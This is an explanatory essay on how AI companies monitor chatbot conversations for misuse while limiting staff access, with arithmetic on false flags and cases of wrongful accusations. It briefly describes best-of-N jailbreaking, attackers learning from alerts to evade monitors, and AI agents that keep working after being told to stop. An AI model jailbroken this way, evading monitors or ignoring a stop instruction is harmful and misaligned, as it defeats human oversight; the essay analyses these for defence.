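An appeal usually comes after somebody has read a user's messages and acted on them. Supporters of a more technical approach want software to check conversations for danger while the company's staff learn little or nothing of what users wrote. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, counts the erosion of privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail. But MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that the choice between verification and privacy "is perhaps a false dichotomy", because secure hardware might allow both.

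A stricter version of this view is that companies shouldn't store conversations at all. Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership*, which introduces an open standard for private AI computing called OpenPCC, argues that prompts are safe from subpoenas, thieves and leaks only if nobody stores them. AI companies already sell something close to this to businesses.

### What zero data retention covers

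Zero data retention (ZDR), under which providers don't store prompts and answers, isn't available for Nora's personal account. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, ZDR mainly covers software that businesses connect to Claude through the API. It excludes every consumer plan, as well as the Team and Enterprise apps except for the programming agent Claude Code. It also excludes features that have to store data, such as uploaded files and batches of queued requests. Anthropic doesn't block most of these features for ZDR customers, so a programmer can send data that ZDR doesn't cover just by using one.

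Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even when zero data retention (ZDR) covers them. Its promise to store nothing therefore holds only as long as its software flags nothing, and the software makes mistakes.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

A provider that stores nothing has to judge each request on its own. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* illustrates the problem with best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The blocked versions would reveal the attack, but only if the provider still had some record of them.

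Some attacks wouldn't trigger any blocks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes conversations that look like ordinary research when read separately but like an attempted cyberattack when read together. Someone using a company's stolen login details may also ask for nothing unusual, so a change in the account's traffic may be the only clue. OpenAI also raises a newer concern about AI agents that keep working after someone has told them to stop.

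CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who points out that no system can detect behavior over time unless it remembers something. People who want companies to store nothing therefore have to accept that some attacks will go unnoticed. Some attacks take much less memory to detect than others. A count of blocked requests could expose best-of-N jailbreaking without storing any text, while catching a spy who asks ordinary-looking questions would probably require the questions themselves or a detailed summary of them.

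### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on, for example in a separate workspace, or do without these models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. When the software flags one, a small set of approved reviewers can open it. A tamper-proof log records every access, and the reviewers can't suppress entries. Anthropic gives a flag as an example of what can lead to human review, so there may be other reasons. It deletes conversations after 30 days unless the software has flagged them or the law requires keeping them. Eligible businesses can add their own encryption keys and get logs of who has accessed their data.

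Many businesses refused to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could cost it business.

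Anthropic then announced a softer version in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The conversations can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Wells Fargo describes the arrangement this way: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business that chose only customer storage might still have Anthropic's reviewers reading flagged conversations.

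In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and described the new safeguards as rolling out in phases. Until the safeguards arrive, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for internal applications. Anthropic may withdraw this arrangement, for example in response to misuse.

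### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Conversations go either into storage the business controls or into OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the business controls. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related conversations. If it finds a risk, OpenAI's staff receive only a category and a severity level, while the business gets the full alert. OpenAI can decide on enforcement from the category and severity level alone. The business can check the alert against its own records and may send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal.

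Gogia describes the companies' disagreement as one about evidence. He said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic's September announcement moved it much closer to OpenAI's position.

OpenAI's documentation from November describes several versions of the system. ZDR with Private Safety Processing requires the business to provide its own storage. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and nobody reviews them unless the law requires it. OpenAI can move a customer from ZDR to Private Retention for particular models after giving written notice. In August the company said customers would control the keys to anything it stored for them. According to the November documentation, OpenAI offers customer-managed keys for data that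 its features store, but the documentation doesn't say whether they also cover the Private Retention logs.

OpenAI also has an exception called Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged conversations. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can notify a customer that certain models no longer come with ZDR. It may then keep the conversations that its classifiers flag as possible violations. Other conversations stay under the customer's existing terms. The documentation doesn't define "severe risk activity", so a customer can't tell in advance what would trigger the exception.

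Every version also keeps OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images, which a person reviews. The company must report such material, so skipping human review would produce more false accusations.

### Who learns about Nora

Suppose Nora still works with Paul and uses a writing tool their employer built on an AI model. On Monday she asks where security cameras usually leave blind spots in a parking garage. On Wednesday she asks how to find out when a colleague leaves work. On Friday she types, "I could kill him. I know where he parks."

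Someone has scratched Nora's car. She suspects Paul and is collecting evidence for her complaint, but the three messages, read together, look like preparation for an attack. A system that connects messages can catch a careful planner whom single-message checks would miss, but here it makes a harmless person look more dangerous.

Perhaps neither system looks for threats like this. Anthropic names cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen login details as examples of what its software looks for, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't list its categories. If both systems did flag Nora, the results would be as follows.

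| Design | What the provider's staff learn | What the employer learns | What Nora learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: 30-day retention | Approved reviewers may read the conversations | No stated alert; access logs if it is eligible and has added them | No stated notice |
| Anthropic: customer storage with fully automated review | They don't need to read anything | The flag, with the conversations in its own cloud account | Whatever her employer tells her |
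| OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | A category and severity, such as "threats, high" | The full alert, with the conversations in its own storage | Whatever her employer tells her |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | They may read the flagged conversations | Advance written notice that the exception applies | No stated notice |

The two designs that hide the most from the provider send the alert to Nora's employer. She may well prefer to have a stranger in another city read her messages, because the stranger can't fire her. Her employer can also call the police more freely than OpenAI can, because the federal ban on disclosing messages covers services offered to the public, and an internal writing tool normally isn't one.

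Anthropic says it developed its design with more than 100 customers, including banks, card networks and a telecom company, but it doesn't mention anyone who represents their employees. Although the design protects a bank's secrets from Anthropic, it doesn't protect the bank's employees from their employer. Employers could apply the same idea internally by first showing a reviewer only the category of a flagged conversation and requiring a second person's approval to open the text.

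### Why consumers don't have this yet

The Next Web notes that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. A bank's spreadsheets can therefore be better shielded from OpenAI's staff than an illness that someone tells ChatGPT about at home.

Technology that hides consumers' messages from the provider already exists. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Meta promises that not even it can read the WhatsApp messages its AI system processes. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, a job posting, describes a team that builds features to keep data private "even from OpenAI", including in ChatGPT. That suggests consumers may get something similar, though the posting doesn't commit OpenAI to monitoring without human readers.

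OpenAI's design depends on having a business that can receive the full alert, and a personal account has no equivalent. If OpenAI sent the alert to the user, someone planning an attack would learn what the software had noticed. If nobody received it, the software would have to act without human review, even when it was wrong. A consumer version would probably need a human reader, either someone at an outside organization or an OpenAI employee who can open a conversation only under narrow conditions.

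### What a customer has to trust

DeepLearning.AI's article points out that hiding data from a company's employees is different from hiding it from the company's systems. To scan an encrypted conversation, software has to decrypt it first. A customer therefore has to trust the machine that decrypts it, the program that reads the text and whoever controls the key.

Confidential computing can protect the text during scanning. Normally, a program's data sits unencrypted in the computer's memory while the program runs, and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, confidential computing moves the program into a trusted execution environment, which the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and whose memory it keeps encrypted. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team,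 discusses this technology as a basis for safety checks.

Before releasing a key, the customer's system can request an attestation from the hardware, a cryptographic report that shows which software is running. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that releases a key only after this check succeeds. If an administrator replaced the approved scanner with a program that copies everything, the check should fail and the conversations should stay encrypted.

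The protection depends on sound hardware. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog by a supporter of confidential computing, warns that the technology's known vulnerabilities grow in number every year and that the infrastructure for attestation doesn't work at scale. A customer who can't check an attestation properly must still rely on the provider's word.

Software updates are harder to handle, because an attestation shows which version is running but not whether that version is harmless. Suppose an update adds a category for "union organizing", or attaches a sentence from the conversation to every label. The hardware would correctly report the new version, and if the customer accepted updates automatically, the customer's system would release the key. To prevent this, somebody has to inspect each update before the customer approves it, but inspection delays updates that fix a hole attackers are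 already using. Tetali lists software updates among the challenges of such systems, along with appeals and incidents.

A customer that holds the key can stop the scanning by withdrawing it, though the provider would presumably then cut off its access to the model. But while the scanner is running, it can read whatever the key unlocks.

A court can also order the customer to hand over its logs. DeepLearning.AI's article notes that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain those logs. The New York Times's court order against OpenAI didn't affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. If a customer now stores conversations only so that OpenAI's software can scan them, it has records that a court could demand.

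### What a label leaves out

If OpenAI receives only the label "threats, high", it can't tell Nora from someone planning a murder. It could ignore the label, ask her employer, or restrict the employer's account. It also may not learn when its software is wrong, because an employer that dismisses the alert has no stated duty to report back. A form with two options, "confirmed" and "harmless", would give OpenAI much of what it needs to measure mistakes without revealing any text.

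The design works badly when the customer is the attacker. A front company that uses the model to plan cyberattacks would receive a full alert about its own activity and could work out what to change. OpenAI can cut the company off based on the label, or invoke Safety Retention to read its later flagged conversations. But OpenAI promises to notify customers before using that exception, so the attackers could leave first.

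OpenAI lets Nora's employer share text for an appeal, but Nora can't appeal on her own. If the employer risks losing its writing tool, it may find taking away her access easier than defending her. If the employer does send the complaint letter, OpenAI can't check that the letter is genuine.

A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text, would solve the second problem. The code changes if anyone alters a single character, and it can't be turned back into the text. OpenAI could store the hash with the label and later use it to check that the letter was the original. Someone could identify a short message by guessing it and comparing hashes, so the calculation should include a random number that only the customer keeps. Anthropic could do the same with scores it keeps longer than the text, and Nora's copy of the letter would then be much stronger evidence.

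Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* describes a private chat service that already keeps violation flags and conversation IDs without keeping the conversation content that its safety check examined. The service may also store encrypted backups of chats, with the keys on the user's device. A user who disputes a flag may therefore have the only readable copy of the conversation.

Emergencies are the hardest case for these designs. If Nora really were about to attack Paul, OpenAI's staff couldn't tell from the label whom she meant or where he parks. In San Francisco, Anthropic at least gave the police a summary of the threat, which OpenAI's staff couldn't write here. Her employer would have the text, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that under Anthropic's similar design the customer has to staff the alert queue.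 A small firm might not open Friday's alert until Monday. Providers could require every customer to name someone who answers at any hour, much as school monitoring companies phone officials at night.

Supporters can reply that both companies built these systems mainly to detect attacks such as hacking, where stopping access quickly often matters more than calling the police. A label may be enough for stopping access. The argument is reasonable for business software but much weaker for consumer chatbots, where people are more likely to write about suicide or killing somebody they know.

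### Safeguards that need no new cryptography

Companies could start to reduce how much their staff read by limiting what the monitoring is for, which wouldn't require redesigning their systems. If a company keeps conversations for 30 days to catch cyberattacks, it could bar its staff from searching them for copyright violations or insults to its chief executive. It would have to publish the categories its software looks for, though not the thresholds or exact tests, and tell customers before adding a category. As of September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its specific criteria, according to DeepLearning.AI's article.

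Companies could also delete the text of flagged conversations soon after a reviewer clears them. Anthropic, for example, could delete it after a week and keep only a count of past flags. This would lose some evidence about people who act slowly, since a message that looks innocent in March may matter in May. But Nora's complaint letter would not still be on a server two years after someone had decided it was harmless.

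Access logs deter snooping only if somebody reads them. An employee who looks up a former partner's chats may leave a complete record that nobody checks until the partner complains, and the partner is unlikely to find out. With two-person access, a second employee has to approve the reason before the first can open the conversation. Microsoft already requires a manager's approval for its Azure reviewers. In an emergency, one person could open the conversation at once and justify it to a colleague the next day. Anthropic offers access logs to eligible businesses. A similar record in consumers' account settings, delayed where necessary, would let Nora find out that somebody had read her messages.

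Outsiders also need to check whether a company follows its own rules. OpenAI's documentation cites a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, and Meta has published one about its WhatsApp system. These papers explain how the systems should work, but somebody still has to verify that they work that way. As of September, according to DeepLearning.AI's article, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. It's unclear whether they will examine how staff handle users' conversations.

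Google's Private AI Compute, which processes personal data in the cloud, shows how much work an audit takes. NCC Group (2025) assigned ten consultants for a total of 100 person-days. They examined the system's architecture and the code for its encrypted connections. The confidential computing platform based on AMD's chips was outside their scope, so customers still had to take an important part of the hardware on trust.

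An audit of human access could be simpler. Auditors could plant invented conversations in the system, some in which the user plans an attack and others like Nora's. They could then compare the access log with what reviewers opened, and later check whether the company had deleted the harmless conversations.

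## How often flags are wrong and what mistakes cost

Auditors could also measure how often a company flags harmless conversations by planting invented ones. Outsiders can't do this now, and no provider publishes how many of its police reports turned out to be unfounded. But attackers are so rare that we can expect even a very accurate system to mostly flag people who aren't planning anything.

### An invented example with 100 million users

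Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. (All numbers here are invented.) A classifier catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users is planning an attack.

Reviewers then read every flagged conversation. They keep 90% of the real cases and clear 99% of the false ones, which leaves 81 planners and about 1,000 harmless users, so about 7.5% of the remaining cases are real. If the company reported all these users, police would visit roughly 12 harmless people for every planner. The other 19 planners would go unreported, because the classifier missed ten and the reviewers cleared nine.

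The classifier is right about 99.9% of harmless users, which sounds excellent. The trouble is the base rate, the share of all users who really are what the monitoring looks for. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, uses a standard formula to take it into account. In slightly simplified notation:

share of flags that are real = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

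Here b is the base rate, s is the share of real cases the system catches, and f is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags. The base rate is one in a million. For the classifier and reviewers together, s is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and f is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Planners left after review | Harmless users left after review | Share who are planners |
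| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 users are planning attacks | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Only 10 users are planning attacks | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless users | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Reviewers clear 90% of false flags | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

If a tenth as many users are planning an attack, the share of flags passing review that are correct falls as much as it would if reviewers let through ten times as many false flags. A company can train its reviewers, but it can't control how many of its users are planning an attack and doesn't know the number.

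The base rate for suicidal thoughts is far higher. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indications of possible suicidal thoughts, according to Particle News. If the invented classifier were equally accurate at detecting this, about 57% of its flags would be correct before any person had read them. The same software could therefore be right most of the time about suicidal talk and wrong more than 99.9% of the time about attacks. (OpenAI's estimate is for people who talk about suicide, and many fewer will attempt it.)

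### When reviewers repeat the classifier's mistakes

The example assumes that reviewers clear 99% of the false flags. This is harder than clearing 99% of ordinary conversations, because the classifier has already removed the ones that look harmless. Reviewers get the thrillers, dark jokes and messages like Nora's.

Suppose a tenth of the false flags are as ambiguous as "I could kill him. I know where he parks", and reviewers clear only half of those but still clear 99% of the rest. About 5,900 harmless users would then remain flagged instead of 1,000, and only 1.4% of the remaining cases would be real. A company that tested its reviewers on a random sample of conversations might never notice the problem.

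Reviewers and classifiers can also make the same mistakes, because classifiers learn from labels that people wrote. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used collections of labeled tweets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Labelers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. The models were much older than the ones companies use in 2026, and the study concerned insults, not threats. But a reviewer who misreads a dialect the way the original labelers did won't correct the classifier's error.

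Human reviewers also disagree with each other. The raters for *PreAct-Bench* scored examples from 0 to 5, and their agreement averaged 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The examples weren't real threats from chatbot users, and trained reviewers with a detailed policy may agree more often. But if agreement on real threats is similarly low, whether police visit Nora could depend on which reviewer opens her case.

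Another difficulty is boredom. In the example, only about one flag in 1,100 is real, so a reviewer who reads 50 a day would see a planner roughly once a month. After weeks of fiction and venting, the reviewer might naturally expect the next case to be harmless too. The assumption that reviewers keep 90% of the real cases may therefore be optimistic. Managers could tell reviewers to pass on anything doubtful, but then they would pass on more harmless users too.

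OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 has a section on "possible rate of error" but gives no error rate. It says that internal experts regularly review the work of the people who assess violations and give them more training when they find patterns of inaccuracy. The experts presumably have to record mistakes to find these patterns, so OpenAI may already have much of the data it would need to publish a rate.

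OpenAI made 200-odd police reports in the third quarter of 2026, far fewer than the 1,081 in the example, although ChatGPT has many more than 100 million users. OpenAI's reviewers are probably much stricter, or its classifiers flag less. But the total doesn't show how accurate the reports are, because 200 reports could include 15 that involve a planned attack (7.5%) or 180 (90%).

### Error rates on real traffic

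The best recent figures from a chatbot company concern weapons rather than threats. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Anthropic that looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When run in the background on real traffic, the software flagged 0.05%, while an earlier version had flagged 0.38%.

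Some of those flags may have been correct, so false flags made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. That is half the rate in the invented example, which suggests the example isn't unfairly pessimistic about software. But threats are harder to judge from the text alone, so the same error rate would be harder to achieve with a threat classifier.

Even a low rate of false flags per exchange can add up. If each harmless exchange independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, someone with 1,000 exchanges would have about a 39% chance of at least one flag. In practice, flags cluster, so most people probably get none while a few get many. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds for whole sessions instead of single messages, because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session.

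Chemists are likely to be flagged often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier system, compares two sets of harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which is written for people with graduate training. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem should shrink somewhat as the software improves. But even with an overall rate of 0.05%, the rate for chemists could be much higher, because they send too small a share of all messages to raise the average much.

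Error rates also change when different people use the same software. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from one public collection of chatbot conversations. The same monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of opening messages from a second collection. The researchers had removed conversations already marked as toxic from both. English made up 46% of the first collection and 79% of the second, and the collections also differed in other ways.

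If the hypothetical classifier's error rate rose by the same factor of 3.6, the share of real cases after review would fall from 7.5% to 2.2%. A company that tests its software in one country and then uses it everywhere could have such a rise in errors without knowing it.

There is less evidence about individual languages. OpenAI said in its 2024 EU report that its previous moderation model had "limited support" for languages other than English. In September 2024 it announced a replacement that did better in 98% of the languages it tested. The new model's results in Spanish, Polish, Vietnamese and several other languages beat the old model's results in English. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the report gives no false-positive rate for any language. The tests also don't show how well the software handles dialects or people who mix languages.

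*SITO* (2026) tests a commercial text filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Many test sets contain as many harmful messages as harmless ones, which makes flags look far more reliable than they would be in use. *SITO* therefore also calculates precision for cases where 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. Even 1% is 10,000 times the base rate in the invented example.

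The other problem is small samples. If a filter flags 0.1% of harmless messages, a test with 300 of them has about a 74% chance of finding no false positives. The filter would then appear perfect, though it would wrongly flag 100,000 people out of 100 million. *SITO* avoids this by using the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the test results.

### How well professionals predict violence

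Psychiatrists and prison services tried to predict violence long before chatbots existed. Criminal justice and forensic psychiatry have more than 200 tools for assessing the risk, and rules typically require staff to use them (Fazel and Wolf, 2018, *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*). Staff may know a person's criminal record, diagnosis and history of drug use, which a chatbot company usually doesn't.

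In 2012 the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues published a meta-analysis of risk assessment tools, covering 73 samples and 24,827 people. Among people whom the tools for predicting violence rated moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit a violent offense. The tools were better at identifying people who would not offend violently, since 91% of those rated low risk did not.

The 41% figure comes from an easier prediction problem than the 7.5% figure, because nearly a quarter of the people in the samples offended during the studies. The odds were therefore about 1 to 3 before anyone was rated. Among people with a moderate or high rating, the odds of violence were about 2 to 3, so the rating roughly doubled the odds. If the odds had started at one in a million, the same doubling would have raised them to only two in a million.

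For a flag to be right half the time at that base rate, a planner has to be about a million times more likely than a harmless user to produce the evidence. The classifier and reviewers in the invented example reach a factor of 81,000, and only 7.5% of their flags are right. Some messages might be strong enough evidence, such as a detailed plan with a photograph of a rifle and tomorrow's date. Nora's message isn't, because so many harmless people write something like it.

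Pistone (2012) argued in *A Critical Review of Research Methods* that psychologists might predict violence more accurately if they also considered personality traits. Even if so, a large improvement in a clinic could still be too small to be useful in a population where almost nobody is violent. The evidence on existing tools is also unsettled. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) began their review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, because the extent and quality of the evidence were uncertain even for patients leaving secure hospitals, where such assessments are routine.

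### False alarms in schools

Schools provide some of the few public counts of how alerts turn out. For the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) examined records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle, the monitoring company, had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

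If Gaggle's reviewers checked these alerts first, as they usually do, the false alarms are the ones that got past human review.

Officials took about a third of the alerts seriously, far more than the 7.5% in the invented example. The higher share is unsurprising because Gaggle looks for violence but also for self-harm and bullying, which are common among teenagers. An alert that officials took seriously may not have meant that anyone was about to get hurt. The counts leave out dangerous messages that Gaggle missed.

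Several of the mistaken flags involved subjects that schools teach or encourage students to discuss. Gaggle flagged photographs by students in one class as possible nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so only students with their own backups could show that the flags were wrong. Natasha Torkzaban, a student at the time, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

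Fiction causes similar trouble. Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district, in one year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's School of Arts and Academics, about one in four students had written something that triggered an alert. One of them, Bryn, had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students may write more fiction, but the figures don't establish that this caused their higher rate.

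A counselor in the same district said that even false alarms let her meet students she doesn't know yet. A mistaken alert may do very little harm to a student who gets a friendly conversation, but an alert in Tennessee led to a night in jail.

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl at a Tennessee middle school was chatting with friends on her school account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother and a lawsuit by her parents, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't talk to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

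The software correctly flagged violent words aimed at an ethnic group. Adults then made the serious mistake of treating her joke as a plan when they could have asked her friends what she meant. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had made it "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring that any threat of mass violence against a school be reported to police immediately. If schools respond by forwarding every flagged threat, they lose the benefit of human review. In the invented example, review raises the share of real cases from 0.09% to 7.5%. Without it, police would have to sort through about 100,000 people to find 90 planners.

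### A father's medical photographs

A mistaken accusation can persist after a police investigation disproves it. In February 2021, a San Francisco father named Mark photographed his toddler's genitals for a medical consultation, in a case The New York Times made public in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). His wife sent the pictures to the doctor, who prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

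Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal, according to Gizmodo. He appealed and lost. Google had also reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passed the report to police, but Mark didn't know that. The police obtained search warrants for his Google data. Ten months later, they told him they had investigated him.

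The San Francisco police cleared Mark, finding "no crime committed". He sent Google the police document, but the company refused to restore his account, even after the Times asked about the case, according to EFF. Houston police also cleared a second father whom Google had reported.

The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that Mark lost more than a decade of personal data, including his emails, contacts and pictures from his son's first years. He also lost his phone plan, which he had bought from Google. Someone who keeps everything with one company can lose the evidence he needs to defend himself, such as messages to his doctor, when he loses his account.

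Human review did not prevent this. Google employees looked through Mark's whole collection of family and friends' photographs, not just the flagged picture, so his family also lost privacy because of the mistake. The pictures did show a naked child, which the software was designed to detect. They were innocent because of the reason he had taken them, much as Nora's complaint letter explains her threat.

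Google now allows two appeals in child safety cases and closes any later ones. Users can add information to the second appeal, which could help someone who has a letter from a doctor. But a person who used both appeals in the first month would have none left if police cleared them after ten months. An exception for new evidence from the police would fix this.

Two well-documented mistakes don't show how common such errors are. In 2021 Google made more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Even if Google was right about 99.9% of those accounts, it disabled about 270 by mistake that year. Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, thought such cases might be more common than people knew, and parents have good reason not to publicize even a false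 accusation of child abuse.

### What a wrong flag can cost

The mildest harm from a mistaken flag is an interrupted conversation. In late October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that it might temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A novelist writing about a murder could seem fixated on violence for months. OpenAI recognizes that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, but its software has to tell these apart each time.

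How many false alarms are acceptable depends heavily on what happens after a flag. If the chat ends, the novelist may lose a few minutes, so a company could tolerate many mistakes of this kind. A paused account might mean a missed deadline. A police visit can do much more harm, even if the officers are polite and leave after ten minutes, because the neighbors see them and the person now has a police record of some sort. Twelve mistaken phone calls from a counselor for every planned attack might seem acceptable, but most people would object to twelve mistaken arrests.

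Automated alerts outside school systems have also led to arrests. A teenage girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours, according to Lurye, who spoke to the girl's lawyer. An arrest without a conviction can still appear in an American background check, generally for up to seven years. An employer who sees it may reject the applicant without asking what happened.

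Police can also respond to a suspected mental health crisis by taking someone to a hospital. In Polk County, Florida, school safety officers received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. The figures don't show how many of these students needed to go. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. An alert can therefore harm even a student who was at risk, perhaps by leading them never to confide in an adult again.

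Flagged records can do harm if they leak. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools what Gaggle had flagged, the schools accidentally gave them almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents, according to Newsday. The files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them. The leak could have exposed the private writing of students Gaggle had wrongly flagged, as well as that of students in danger.

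If OpenAI wrongly reported Nora, she could lose the account that holds her complaint letter, have to explain a police visit to her family, and find that a prospective employer has heard about it. If police told Paul that she had threatened to kill him, he might spend months afraid of somebody who was never going to hurt him.

### Why nobody can count the unfounded reports

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* doesn't give the number of police referrals or the share of any reports that proved unfounded. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks, including the San Francisco threat against its chief executive, without a published threshold for either report. Appeals can't show how often police reports are wrong, because so few banned users appeal and a ban is a different decision from a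 police report.

School monitoring companies also keep their false alert rates private, so the public learns them only when a district tracks its own alerts, as Lawrence did.

A company would need to hear back from the police to know whether a report was right. OpenAI makes a few hundred reports a quarter, so it could ask each agency whether it found a real danger, found none or couldn't tell, and publish the totals without identifying anyone. Agencies might often answer that they couldn't tell. Officers who find no weapon or plan can't rule out that their visit changed the person's mind, and an arrest may rest only on the messages that alarmed the company.

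One of the cases OpenAI cites as evidence that its referrals help has this problem. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Rijo reports that he spent 54 days in custody and was released in August on the condition that he wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty. OpenAI's report may have saved a child, or it may have led to a man being jailed for almost two months and separated from his son over a killing he wasn't planning.

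## What reports to police prevent and whom monitoring deters

OpenAI and Anthropic rarely discuss individual reports to the police, so the public usually learns of one only when it leads to an arrest. Two arrests in Florida in 2026 began with such reports. In the first case, the police found a woman who was already receiving threats. In the second, almost all the public evidence so far is what the user typed.

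### OpenAI's report on Darren Zhou

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about the end of a six-month relationship. He soon wrote about kidnapping, raping and killing his former girlfriend, who was 21, and said he would kill her by the end of the month. Court documents described by Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT to Plot Ex-Girlfriend's*, include a plan to wait for her with flowers in her gym's parking lot, and to shoot her and then himself if she rejected him.

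In May OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which alerted the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, according to the local news site BocaNewsNow (Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*). The disclosure covered about two months of messages in which Zhou named weapons he said he had bought and described tracking the woman's schedule.

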